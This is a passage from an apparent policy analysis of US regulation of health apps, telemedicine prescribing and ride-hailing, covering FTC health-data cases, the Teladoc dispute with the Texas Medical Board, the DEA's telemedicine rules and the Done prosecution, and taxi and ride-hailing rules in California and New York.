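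The FTC did not enforce the rule until February 2023, more than 13 years later. It had passed up an obvious opportunity in its case against Flo, which ended in a settlement announced in January 2021. The order required Flo to obtain consent before sharing health data, commission an independent privacy review, notify affected users and tell the recipients to destroy the data. Flo paid nothing because the FTC had charged it with deception, and the law provides no civil penalty for a first deception. A lawyer writing on JD Supra criticised the agency for not applying the breach rule, which does carry penalties.

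That September the FTC's policy statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021) warned that the rule applied to health apps and that a company could commit a "breach" by sharing data without permission as well as by being hacked. The commission adopted the statement 3–2 along party lines, according to Mondaq's *FTC Adopts Policy Statement On Privacy Breaches By Health Apps* (2021). *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan on the Health Breach Notification Rule* (2021) argued that the pandemic had pushed more people towards health apps whose makers were careless with data.

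GoodRx was the first company to pay a penalty under the rule, $1.5 million, or less than three cents for each person who had visited or used the service since 2017. The order also permanently barred the company from disclosing health information to third parties for advertising, which probably mattered more to its business.

A month later the FTC announced a settlement with BetterHelp, an online counselling service whose sign-up questionnaire asked about depression and suicidal thoughts. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given Facebook the email addresses of customers and disclosed that they had previously been in therapy, so that Facebook could find similar people to advertise to. This brought in tens of thousands of paying customers. BetterHelp agreed to stop sharing health data for advertising and to pay $7.8 million in refunds. The Associated Press reported that some 800,000 people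 were eligible for just under $10 each, for a service that cost $60 to $90 a week. BetterHelp admitted no wrongdoing and told Fortune (2023) that its conduct was standard for the industry, which the app studies suggest was true.

The GoodRx case raises a fairness problem because the advertising campaign at the centre of the complaint took place two years before the FTC published its reading of the rule. Brito's criticism of the FCC, that it had enforced a speech, applies fairly well here too. GoodRx settled, so no court tested the FTC's reading. But GoodRx had broken an explicit promise to its users, so it could hardly claim that it had thought the sharing acceptable.

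The FTC then turned its warning into binding law, as Cortez recommends. It proposed an amendment in May 2023, received about 120 comments and passed the final text in April 2024, again by 3–2. The amended rule, which took effect on July 29, 2024, expressly covers health apps and defines a breach to include unauthorised disclosure. It also covers health information that a company infers from other data, and violations can cost $51,744 each, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024).

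The two dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, had a serious legal objection. The statute concerns information that a health care provider, insurer or clearinghouse has created or received. To reach apps, the FTC defined "health care services or supplies" so broadly that an app developer counts as a provider. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *FTC Issues Final Version of Revised Health Breach Notification Rule* reports that the dissenters thought this stretched the statute to cover a large number of apps. Their reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "provider", but it would exclude most of the companies that now hold such data from a rule that Congress wrote for companies HIPAA did not cover. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, which made an opponent of the amendment responsible for enforcing it.

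### The limits of deception law

The amended rule is still mostly about notice. It does not limit how much data an app collects or how the developer uses it internally, and it allows sharing that users have authorised. For everything else, the FTC relies on its general power over deceptive and unfair practices, which it used against Instant Blood Pressure and Flo.

But a deception case requires a misleading statement. A developer whose privacy policy vaguely discloses that it shares data with "partners" has not legally deceived anyone, and after the Flo order a lawyer might well advise a client to promise less. The FTC can also challenge a practice as unfair without a broken promise, but it must then show substantial injury to consumers. This is hard when the visible result is, for example, an advertisement for blood pressure pills.

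The FTC's cases also came late, after outsiders had found the evidence. Flo stopped sending the data after a news article in February 2019, and the FTC settlement followed 23 months later. Consumer Reports exposed GoodRx in 2020, three years before the FTC acted. According to the complaint against BetterHelp, the company had falsely denied press reports about its data sharing. By the time of the orders, the recipients had held the data for years. Facebook had been free to use some of it for its own research and to improve its advertising, and an order to request deletion could not undo any such use.

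Each order also binds only one company. Huckvale and colleagues found 17 apps in their sample that sent data to Facebook or Google without accurately disclosing it. At the rate the FTC was bringing cases, it would have needed years to deal with those 17 alone.

### Europe's rule covers every holder

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data. Li's *Patient rights and AI medical chatbots* explains that the GDPR classes health data as sensitive. An organisation may process such data only on one of a short list of grounds, and the most important for apps is the user's explicit consent. Data about a pregnancy therefore has the same special status in a fertility app as in a hospital file. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

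The GDPR would have covered every transfer in the GoodRx story, but it is much less clear that apps in Europe behaved better. Grundy and colleagues read companies' policies before and after the regulation took effect in May 2018 and found that some developers disclosed more of their sharing afterwards, which is how they identified the last two of their 19 apps. They recorded the apps' traffic only before that date, so their study cannot show whether apps sent less data afterwards. MobiHealthNews mentions another study, from early 2019, which found that many health apps were insecure and fell short of the GDPR's requirements.

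Flo's case is another reason for doubt. The FTC accused it of breaking the Privacy Shield, an agreement on personal data sent from the EU to the United States, so Flo evidently had European users. It kept sending health data to Facebook for about nine months after the GDPR took effect, and stopped when a newspaper found out. This is weak evidence because it covers only one company, and European regulators have had years since then to enforce the law. A proper test would compare the traffic from the same apps in Europe and America, before and after 2018.

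### The states and Congress

Some American states have moved towards the European model, so a user's protection now depends partly on where she lives. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers consumer health data that HIPAA does not. Companies need consent to collect or share more data than the requested service requires, and a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. Residents can sue, so enforcement does not depend on a busy agency. Utah's narrower law, described by Moen (2026) in *ai therapy apps and your privacy*, covers the data that people give to mental health chatbots.

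The broadest current proposal in Congress is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which a Senate committee approved 22–0 on July 30, 2026. According to the bill text quoted in *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, an analysis by the health data software company Sahha, HHS would have 18 months to write rules for apps and wearables at least as protective as HIPAA's. The rules would cover information that no doctor or insurer ever held. Companies could not give the data to government bodies without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. The committee removed a clause that would have required companies to tell users, before collecting data such as step counts, that HIPAA did not protect it. Most Americans mistakenly believe that HIPAA protects such data, and the clause was the only duty on app makers that would have applied without waiting for HHS. The record does not show who asked for the clause's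 removal.

Copying HIPAA's standard would not solve the whole problem, because organisations under HIPAA have leaked data in the same way. About a third of the top 100 American hospitals sent details of people's appointments to Facebook, according to The Markup's *The FTC Is Taking on Telehealth's Data Sharing Problem* (2023). Ofonagoro's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) reports that lawmakers have also proposed a ban on selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

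HHS meanwhile finished a revision of the Privacy Rule that will send more records to apps. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, calculates that the revision took almost six years from proposal to final text. It gives providers 15 days to answer a patient's request for records and requires them to transfer electronic records to a personal health app free of charge, according to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Patients have good reasons to want these transfers, since a complete record helps a new doctor and, increasingly, an AI agent that reads it for them. But HIPAA will not protect the app's copy unless the app operates on behalf of a provider or insurer.

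## Online doctors, state medical boards and remote prescribing

A doctor who treats patients through an app generally needs a medical licence from every American state where those patients are, whereas an app developer can collect health data from people in all fifty states without one. State medical boards issue the licences, set standards of practice and discipline doctors who break them. Doctors usually hold most of the seats on these boards, because judging a doctor's work takes medical knowledge. In Texas, the governor appoints 19 members, 12 of whom must be doctors.

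Many of these members also earn their living in the market they regulate, so a board's decisions about who may practise and how affect the competition its own members face. In 1971 Stigler used occupational licensing as one of his main examples of regulation that serves the regulated industry. The internet made this conflict of interest worse, because a doctor in Virginia with a Texas licence could now compete with family practices across Texas.

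### Teladoc and the Texas Medical Board

Teladoc sold employers a subscription that let their staff consult a doctor by telephone. The patient filled in a medical history online, and a doctor licensed in the patient's state read it, called back and prescribed a medicine if that seemed appropriate. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015), recorded a typical price of $40, compared with an average of $145 for a visit to a doctor and $1,957 for a visit to an emergency room. About half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor. Teladoc's doctors did not prescribe controlled drugs, so the dispute concerned ordinary medicines such as antibiotics.

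Under a 2003 rule, Texas doctors had to establish a "proper professional relationship" before prescribing, which meant reaching a diagnosis by accepted practices "such as" a patient history and a physical examination. In June 2011 the state medical board wrote to Teladoc, saying that the rule required a face-to-face examination. The letter was the kind of threat Wu recommends, but a Texas appeals court ruled against the board in 2014. It held that the board had in effect changed "such as" to "including", and so had amended its rule without following the required procedure.

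The Texas Medical Board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, which a state court blocked after finding no imminent danger to the public. In April the board adopted a permanent rule through the normal procedure. It required doctors to meet new patients in person or see them by video while the patients were at an established medical site. A patient's home would count only if it had the equipment for a remote physical examination. Teladoc, which earned 23% of its 2014 revenue in Texas, had already concluded that it could not afford to set up sites. It sued on April 29, and a federal court suspended the rule on May 29, five days before it was due to take effect.

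Teladoc had sued under antitrust law, from which state regulators are usually immune. The Supreme Court had narrowed that immunity two months earlier, in a case about North Carolina's dental board. Most of the board's members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. The board had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, a service they sold for less than dentists did. By six votes to three, the Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that regulatory capture can occur in many ways, so it made little sense to single out boards with practitioners on them.

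The Texas board did not claim immunity when it opposed the injunction, but it did later in 2015. In December the court refused to dismiss the case. *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards*, from Health Law Advisor, places that decision in a trend towards closer scrutiny of such boards. The board appealed but withdrew in 2016. In May 2017 the Texas legislature settled the matter by passing a law that lets a doctor take on a new patient by video, or by telephone if the doctor also uses relevant images or medical records. Teladoc dropped its suit that autumn, more than six years after the board's first letter.

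### Whether the rule made patients safer

The board's only defence of the rule on its merits was that it would improve care. It submitted statements from doctors, one of whom described a patient whose Teladoc doctor had prescribed antibiotic ear drops for ear pain. A later physical examination revealed a sinus infection. The board also pointed out that only about a third of patients let Teladoc send its notes to their regular doctor. Teladoc responded by citing a patient whose telephone doctor had recognised the early stages of a heart attack and sent him to an emergency room.

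The best data came from a 2014 study by the research institute RAND, which examined how Teladoc was used at a large public employer in California. For the three conditions that Teladoc treated most often, 6% of its calls led to follow-up care, compared with 13% of visits to a doctor's office and 20% of visits to an emergency room. The board had cited the same study as finding that telephone consultations could cause misdiagnosis and more follow-up visits. Ateev Mehrotra, one of the two researchers, told the court that the board had taken hypotheses from the study's introduction and presented them as results.

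A low follow-up rate is only indirect evidence of good care. Teladoc's users in the study were younger and healthier than other patients, which could account for part of the gap. A patient whom a doctor wrongly reassures may also not seek follow-up care. But the board bore the burden of showing that its rule would improve care, and it had no statistics of its own.

The board's tolerance of other telephone medicine is harder to defend. A Texas doctor on call for a colleague could treat that colleague's patients by telephone without having met them, and physician assistants with delegated authority could prescribe after a telephone call. The board replied that on-call doctors usually share a practice and can see the patient's records, but one plaintiff testified that he had worked on call without access to electronic records. If the board was worried about patients whom the prescriber had never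 examined, it had reason to restrict these arrangements too. Both arrangements helped established practices, which Teladoc competed with.

The first two steps of Carpenter and Moss's test are fairly easy to apply here. The state was short of doctors, so the public had an interest in care that was available as well as safe. The rule would have made care scarcer and more expensive, without good evidence that it would make care safer. The third step, intent, is less certain. Members of the industry caused the change, since doctors on the board voted for the rule, but they may have sincerely believed that a diagnosis requires a physical examination, as doctors had long been taught. The board did not contest, for the purpose of the injunction, that its members had conspired, but this was a choice about which points to argue and does not prove anything about their motives. The case for capture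 is still stronger than in the WHOOP dispute, because competitors wrote the rule themselves and misdescribed the main study. At most it was weak capture, since the same board also disciplined incompetent doctors, including any who worked by telephone.

### The registration that Congress asked for in 2008

The federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates controlled drugs, which Teladoc avoided, alongside the state boards. It registers everyone who prescribes these drugs and sorts the drugs into schedules by medical use and risk of abuse. Schedule II includes stimulants such as Adderall, and Schedules III to V include many sleeping pills and buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. The DEA had still not written a rule that Congress had asked for when Texas was defending its rule protecting established doctors.

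Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) recounts that he had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him. In 2008 Congress passed an act in his name that requires at least one in-person evaluation before a doctor prescribes a controlled drug over the internet. The act made seven exceptions, most of them narrow. One, for example, covers a patient who is at a DEA-registered clinic during the call. The exception with the most potential was a special registration, which would let approved doctors prescribe to patients they had never met. The DEA had to decide who could get one and how.

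Ten years later, the DEA had still not issued the regulations. In October 2018 Congress ordered it to issue final ones within a year, but it missed that deadline. The law firm McDermott's note *DEA Releases Telehealth Special Registration Proposal* dates the first proposal to January 2025, more than 16 years after the act.

In March 2020, the DEA responded to the pandemic by using one of the seven exceptions, which applies in a public health emergency. Two letters let registered practitioners prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V by video to patients they had never met in person. They could prescribe buprenorphine after only a telephone call. This response was quick and probably necessary, but it removed the in-person check without adding the vetting or record-keeping that a registration could have required.

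In March 2023, as the emergency was ending, the DEA proposed to bring back much of the old rule. The proposal would have let new patients receive a 30-day supply of some drugs, but no Schedule II drugs, before seeing a doctor in person. The public sent 38,369 comments in a month. The DEA and the health department then extended the waiver in full, and again in October 2023, November 2024 and December 2025. They published the last extension, DEA and HHS's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), on the day the third one ran out. They skipped the usual public comment period, saying there was no time for one, though they had set the deadline themselves 13 months earlier.

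The DEA had reasons for caution, but caution cannot justify its delay after 2020, because the waiver was looser than any of the rules the agency was considering. The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2025), the first proposal for the registration, cites a 2021 poll in which 75% of physicians felt that telemedicine limited their ability to judge whether a patient was misusing prescription drugs. The poll measured opinions, not outcomes, and the DEA acknowledged that a company that sells laboratory tests had commissioned it.

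This kind of delay is also hard to challenge. Teladoc could sue over a specific rule and have it suspended within a month. Courts can order an agency to issue an overdue rule but seldom do, and after 2020 the telehealth companies had little reason to seek such an order, since the waiver gave them most of what they wanted.

### Prescriptions under the waiver

Remote prescribing of controlled drugs became common. The DEA and the health department cite unpublished data from 258 health care organisations, which issued an estimated 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs in 2024. More than 7 million of these, about 16%, went to patients without a prior in-person evaluation.

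Done, a Californian startup that charged a monthly fee for treating attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, was one of the companies that grew under the waiver. DEA's *Digital Health Company Founder/CEO & Clinical President Sentenced* (2026) describes how it worked. Done spent more than $40 million on social media advertisements, many of which suggested to people with ordinary inattentiveness that they had the disorder. It capped first appointments at half the usual length and pressed its clinicians to prescribe stimulants. After the first appointment, the software sent the clinician an automatic message that the patient wanted a refill, and the clinician signed. Done paid some clinicians up to $60,000 a month for signing. Its clinical president, David Brody, prescribed 394,324 pills to 6,559 people whose records he had never read. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician, and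 some refills continued after the patient had died.

Done distributed over 37 million pills in total. Large pharmacy chains began blocking its prescriptions in 2022, two years before federal agents arrested Brody and the founder, Ruthia He. A jury convicted both in November 2025. The case was the first federal prosecution of a telehealth company's alleged drug distribution, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Founder of telehealth startup Done convicted in Adderall fraud scheme*. In July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million.

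In 2022, federal investigators began examining stimulant prescribing at Cerebral, a larger mental health company, and it stopped prescribing most controlled drugs that year. In November 2024 it agreed to pay $3.65 million under a non-prosecution agreement over business practices that had encouraged improper prescribing.

Without the waiver, the 2008 act would have required Done to arrange an in-person appointment for each new customer, and the company could hardly have grown so fast. But Done's conduct was illegal even under the waiver, which still required a legitimate medical purpose for every prescription. The act would not have prevented the automatic refills, because after one in-person evaluation a doctor may prescribe remotely to the same patient indefinitely.

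But remote care also reaches patients who would otherwise have gone without treatment. The clearest evidence of what happens when it stops comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people. Medicare's separate pandemic rules on paying for telemedicine lapsed on September 30, 2025, and telemedicine visits in its traditional programme fell by 24% over the next 17 days. The drop shows how much patients relied on these visits, but not how many went to a clinic instead or how many became sicker.

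Researchers have studied health outcomes mainly for opioid addiction. A 2022 study by Jones and colleagues in JAMA Psychiatry compared 105,240 Medicare patients who began addiction care before the pandemic with 70,538 who began around its start. The share who used telehealth for this care rose from 0.6% to 19.6%, and the share who received medication rose from 10.8% to 12.6%. In the later group, the odds of needing medical treatment for an overdose were about a third lower among telehealth users than among other patients. However, the overall overdose rate was about 18% in both the earlier and later groups, so the telehealth users may just have had more stable lives.

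Hailu and colleagues, in JAMA Network Open in 2023, reduced that problem by comparing clinicians who had moved most of their visits online with those who had moved very few, instead of comparing patients. Among 11,801 insured patients with opioid addiction, they found no significant difference in medication treatment or in overdoses and related events. Together the two studies suggest that remote treatment for opioid addiction is about as safe as treatment in a clinic, but they are only weak evidence that it prevents overdoses. Neither isolates the effect of the DEA's waiver, since payment rules and much else changed at the same time, and neither covers the stimulants that Done sold.

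### The rule of December 2026

The DEA finally published a permanent rule on December 2, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the agency doesn't expect to open applications until June, and the waiver's terms continue until August 15. Doctors who apply by then may keep prescribing by video while they wait for a decision. Kuntz explains in *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (2026) that one registration covers Schedules III to V, and an advanced one adds Schedule II for seven specialties, including psychiatry, paediatrics and neurology. A doctor must also pay $55 every three years for each state where she has patients.

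The DEA's draft rule had been much stricter. It would have limited remote prescriptions to half of a doctor's Schedule II total and required doctor and patient to be in the same state for those drugs. After reading 6,475 comments, the DEA dropped both provisions. It also replaced a check of every state's prescription database with a check of the states where the patient is likely to obtain the drug. The telehealth lobby ATA Action (2026) lists these changes among its "key wins", and the American Medical Association (AMA) claims credit for several of them in *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*. Their success does not amount to regulatory capture, because the DEA itself concluded that checking every state's database was impracticable, and the same-state requirement would have defeated much of the purpose of telemedicine.

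A more worrying concession is that the DEA has dropped, "at this time", the draft's requirement that telemedicine platforms register alongside the doctors who use them. At Done, executives designed the short appointments, the automatic refills and the pay that rewarded clinicians for signing them. Under the final rule, the DEA can refuse or withdraw a clinician's registration, but the company that employs her does not need one, so prosecutors would again have to build a criminal case after the pills had gone out. From 2028, pharmacies must report prescriptions issued under the new registrations, which may expose the next such company sooner, but doctors' annual reports do not begin until 2032.

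## Ride-hailing apps and taxi regulation

When California regulated ride-hailing in 2013, it required permits for companies but not for drivers, the opposite of the DEA's choice. The state acted quickly, little more than a year after Lyft began matching passengers in San Francisco with people driving their own cars. But its rule did not limit the number of cars or protect drivers' pay, problems that New York City took up in 2018.

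### The purposes of taxi rules

Cities have traditionally limited the number of taxis, fixed their fares, required commercial insurance, and checked drivers' criminal and driving records. Fixed fares and driver checks suit street hailing, because someone standing at the kerb can't compare prices or find out whether the driver who stops has a conviction for assault. Insurance also protects people who never chose the cab, such as a cyclist it hits.

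An app can show the price before the ride and record the driver and the route, which weakens the case for a fixed fare. The reasons for requiring insurance and for some control over the number of cars remained, because someone still has to pay the hospital bill when a driver hits a cyclist, and extra cars add to traffic however passengers find them. Limits on the number of cars already had a bad reputation by the time these apps arrived, largely because of their effects in New York.

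### New York's medallions

In the 1930s, New York had at least 16,900 taxis. According to the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), which the city set up to study the trade's collapse, the aldermen thought this was too many because drivers earned little and the streets were congested. In 1937 they capped the number of licences, known as medallions, at 13,595. Owners let some lapse, and the number stayed at 11,787 from the 1940s until 1996.

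Owners could sell their medallions. If anyone could have obtained a new licence for the official fee, nobody would have paid much more than that for an existing one, so the sale price roughly measures the extra income that buyers expected from the cap. The task force collected the prices up to 2019, and the last figure comes from *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026).

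| Date | Price of one medallion |
|---|---|
| After the Second World War | $2,500 |
| 1961 | $21,000–23,000 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| March 2014 (average at city auction) | $1,164,378 |
| January 2018 (average) | $188,796 |
| November 2019 (average) | $164,518 |
| October 2026 | about $100,000 |

These prices are not adjusted for inflation, and the 2014 figure is for corporate medallions, which cost more than those for individual owners. Even so, people who had bought early became rich. The city also raised about $359 million by auctioning 400 medallions between November 2013 and March 2014. In a 2013 presentation, its Taxi and Limousine Commission listed a rise of more than 500% in medallion values among its accomplishments.

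The crash had other causes besides ride-hailing. Rosenthal, who investigated the trade for the New York Times, found that lenders had made risky loans and that some industry leaders had deliberately overpaid for medallions to push prices up. A typical loan fell due after three or four years, but at the monthly rate of repayment it would have taken 25 to 30 years to clear. Borrowers had to refinance before the balance fell due, which was easy while medallion prices rose and often impossible once they fell. Mohammed Hoque, a driver who earned about $30,000 a year, signed a loan in 2014 that required him to pay $1.7 million.

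Medallion taxis then lost many of their passengers to the apps. Their trips fell from about 485,000 a day in 2014 to 296,000 by early 2018, when the apps were making 600,000. More than 950 medallion owners filed for bankruptcy, and at least eight drivers killed themselves in 2018, according to *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (Khalifeh, 2026). Three credit unions that specialised in medallion loans failed, costing the federal fund that insures credit unions about $765 million.

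This harm fell between a transport regulator and several financial ones. The taxi commission licensed the brokers who arranged the loans, but did not propose rules requiring them to explain loan terms in plain language until 2019. It was also slow to recognise the fall in prices. When the New York Times reported a 17% drop in November 2014, a commission spokesperson called the findings "speculative" and "misleading", according to WNYC's *Taxi Medallion Prices Drop 17%* (2014).

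### California, from citation to permit

In California, cities regulate taxis, which people may hail in the street, and the state's Public Utilities Commission regulates limousines and other cars that passengers book in advance. In October 2010 the commission's staff told Uber, then called UberCab, to stop running a limousine service without authority, but the company kept operating.

In 2012 Lyft and Sidecar began arranging rides in drivers' own cars. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission sent cease-and-desist letters to both companies and to Uber, and that autumn issued each a $20,000 citation. According to LAist's *LA sides with taxi companies*, the grounds were that the companies had not filed proof of liability insurance or of workers' compensation cover for drivers. None of the three shut down.

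On December 20, 2012, five weeks after it cited Uber, the commission opened a rulemaking. It then made interim agreements that let the companies operate during the rulemaking. Its agreement with Uber, announced on January 31, 2013, suspended the citation and the cease-and-desist notice. In return, Uber accepted requirements including proof of insurance and checks of driving and criminal records, according to the commission's statement in The Next Web's *Uber enters an operating agreement with California regulators* (2013).

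The California Public Utilities Commission issued its final rules on September 19, 2013, nine months after the rulemaking began, in *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013). The commission had first used threats, as Wu recommends, and then replaced them with binding law, as Cortez recommends. It also had the statutory authority that the FCC had lacked over internet providers.

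The companies had disputed that authority. Uber argued that it was a software company. It compared itself with Google, which had offered an app that displayed a household's power use and had not become an electricity supplier by doing so. The commission replied that Uber collected the fare and kept a share of it. Lyft and Sidecar said that their passengers paid voluntary donations. The commission cited its 1965 ruling that the owner of a skating arena needed a licence to drive customers there, even for free, because the rides brought him business.

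The decision created a new category, the "transportation network company", for any organisation that uses an app to connect paying passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles. Its main duties were to:

- obtain a permit from the state, and pay the commission a third of one percent of its Californian revenue from these rides;
- carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident while drivers were "providing TNC services";
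- check each driver's criminal record before the first ride, and driving record then and every three months, and turn away people with certain convictions;
- train drivers, and suspend any driver whom a passenger reported for drink or drugs until it had investigated;
- put each car through a 19-point inspection every year;
- show the passenger a picture of the driver and the car, including its number plate;
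- refuse street hails, and stay out of airports that had not authorised the service;
- report each year on accidents, drivers' hours, requests for wheelchair-accessible cars, and rides accepted and refused in each postal district.

The commission did not fix fares or limit the number of cars. It also declined to say whether drivers were employees, because it considered their status part of the companies' "business model".

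California's commission could regulate these rides only if they were "prearranged", meaning that passengers had booked them in advance. Washington State required at least 15 minutes between booking and ride, and an international association of transport regulators had suggested 30. The California commission set no minimum. It counted a ride as prearranged if the passenger requested it through the app before getting in, even if the car was around the corner. The old distinction between hailing and booking had depended on the time it took to send a car, and smartphones had nearly eliminated that time. With a 30-minute minimum, most of these rides would not have counted as prearranged, and cities would have had a strong claim to regulate them as taxis.

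### The order from Los Angeles

Los Angeles had already made that claim. On June 24, 2013, while the interim agreements were in force, its taxicab administrator, Thomas Drischler, sent Uber, Lyft and Sidecar letters ordering them to stop picking up passengers in the city. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. taxi operators protest app-summoned ‘bandit’ drivers* (2013) reports that the letters threatened unlicensed drivers with fines, arrest and the impounding of their cars. Officials said four Uber drivers had been arrested in the previous month. The city allowed 2,300 cabs. Drischler thought it was absurd to call passengers' payments donations.

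The companies replied that the state had authorised them. A Sidecar manager said the company had an agreement to operate statewide and would stay in Los Angeles (Winter, 2013, *Los Angeles Car-Sharing Companies Receive Cease-and-Desist Order*). A driver could comply with the state's interim terms and still risk arrest by the city. The September decision largely settled the conflict in the state's favour, and city officials lost the power to decide how many such cars would use their streets.

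### Gaps in the first rules

The new insurance requirement proved inadequate within four months. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver hit and killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco. He had the app open but no passenger, and Uber said he had not been providing its service. One of the commissioners had said in September that cover would apply "at all times while these vehicles are operating on a commercial basis" (California Public Utilities Commission, 2013), but the decision did not make clear whether this included waiting for a request. The legislature required cover for the waiting period in a 2014 law that took effect in July 2015.

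The reporting duty was a good idea, but it worked badly. In January 2016 the commission found Uber's Californian subsidiary in contempt for failing to comply with the 2013 decision (*Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Finding Rasier-CA, LLC, in Contempt*) and imposed a $7.6 million penalty over missing data. The subsidiary held the state permit but had no employees. *Decision on Phase III.B. Tracks II and IV Issues* (2018), a commissioner's proposed decision, explains that Uber's own staff investigated the subsidiary's safety incidents and complaints. It would have required the parent company to register too, and it acknowledges that in 2013 the commission knew very little about Uber's part in the business.

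A footnote to the 2013 decision also let companies file their annual reports confidentially, and the commission treated the reports as confidential by default until March 2020. City planners and researchers therefore could not see how many rides took place on a given street.

The reports would have helped to measure ride-hailing's effect on congestion. In 2013 the commission hoped that ride-hailing would reduce congestion, and deferred the subject to a workshop a year later. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues tested whether it had done so in San Francisco in a 2019 paper in Science Advances. They estimated ride-hailing traffic from data collected automatically from the companies' apps, then used a traffic model to compare the city in 2010 and 2016, with and without ride-hailing. Weekday delay rose by 62%. In the model without ride-hailing, it rose by 22%, because population and employment had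 also grown. The 22% is simulated, but modest errors in the model could not explain the difference.

The annual reports did not have a separate category for sexual assault. Uber published the first national figures in December 2019, disclosing 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault on its American trips in 2017 and 2018, or about one for every 385,000 trips. When the state commission demanded details of the Californian cases, Uber refused, citing the victims' privacy, and eventually settled the dispute for $9 million. In 2025 the New York Times obtained court records showing that passengers and drivers had reported sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 American Uber trips from 2017 to 2022. Uber had disclosed 12,522 reports for those years, covering only the most serious categories. It said that about three quarters of the larger total concerned less serious conduct, such as comments on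 someone's appearance. Taxi regulators have never published a comparable national count, so it is impossible to tell whether an app ride is more dangerous than a cab ride.

### Studies of road deaths

Ride-hailing could reduce road deaths by taking drunk people home, or increase them by adding traffic and distracting drivers with their phones. Reports of accidents involving Uber's cars cannot show which effect is larger, because they omit the crashes prevented when drunk people don't drive and the crashes between other cars caused by heavier traffic. Researchers have instead compared road deaths in places where the services launched at different times, but their results conflict.

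Brad Greenwood and Sunil Wattal found in 2017 that alcohol-related road deaths in California fell by 3.6% to 5.6% after the arrival of UberX, Uber's cheaper service. Earlier, Noli Brazil and David Kirk had found no association between Uber's arrival and road deaths of any kind, including alcohol-related ones, in the 100 most populous American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2014. John Barrios, Yael Hochberg and Hanyi Yi compared American cities as ride-hailing spread and found about 3% more road deaths, with increases among both pedestrians and people in cars.

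In 2021, Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis proposed an explanation for the disagreement. The earlier studies recorded only whether Uber was available in a place, which treated a service with a few dozen cars the same as one with thousands. Anderson and Davis used Uber's monthly ride counts for small districts and showed that availability explained less than 3% of the variation in use. When they used availability as their measure, their results were as inconsistent as those of the earlier studies. With the ride counts, they estimated that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%, mostly at night and on weekends.

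This is the best evidence so far, since the timing fits the theory that the rides replace drunk driving. It isn't conclusive, because people take more rides in districts that are changing in other ways, and Uber owns the data, so other researchers cannot easily check the result. The question would have been much easier to answer if a regulator had published ride counts from 2014.

### New York's cap and pay floor

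New York regulated the apps' cars and drivers under its existing licensing system for "black cars", which served mostly business customers by appointment. The city could therefore check drivers from the start, but it had no limit on the number of cars. In 2015, when the city had about 60,000 licensed for-hire vehicles, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap and then dropped it after the companies pushed back, according to Axios' *NYC votes to cap ride-hailing cars and set minimum driver wage* (2018). By March 2018 there were about 130,000, and the city was licensing another 2,000 a month.

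That August the city council stopped new licences for 12 months (*L.L. 2018/147*) and ordered minimum payments for drivers. CNN (2018) reported that New York was the first American city to adopt either measure. The council acted because of low earnings and congested streets, as the aldermen had in 1937. In 2019 the taxi commission extended the cap and promised in testimony to review it every six months after the first year, using data on congestion, pay and service (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2019). No one had reviewed the medallion cap in this way.

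New York City's pay floor for ride-hailing drivers took effect in February 2019. The UCLA Labor Center's *Analysis of High Volume For-Hire Vehicle Data for New York City* (2023), written for the taxi workers' union, estimated that the floor was worth $27.86 an hour before expenses and $17.22 after them. The city set the floor per trip, using a formula that accounted for the share of working time drivers spent with a passenger. Drivers had been spending about 40% of their time between rides, which cost the companies little and kept passengers' waits short. The formula was meant to give the companies a reason to keep their drivers busy.

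Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, examined nearly 500 million trips that the companies reported to the city. Before the pay floor took effect, almost half of trips paid less than the new minimum, and within months 99% met it. Between June 2018 and June 2019, drivers' average hourly pay before expenses rose 8.8%, from $28.27 to $30.75. Fares rose 5.9% before tolls and fees. The average wait fell from 5.8 minutes to 4.8, although Uber had warned that the cap would make rides less reliable. The number of trips from April to December rose 5.9% from a year earlier, compared with 3.6% in Chicago, which had neither a cap nor a pay floor, and 8.3% in Seattle.

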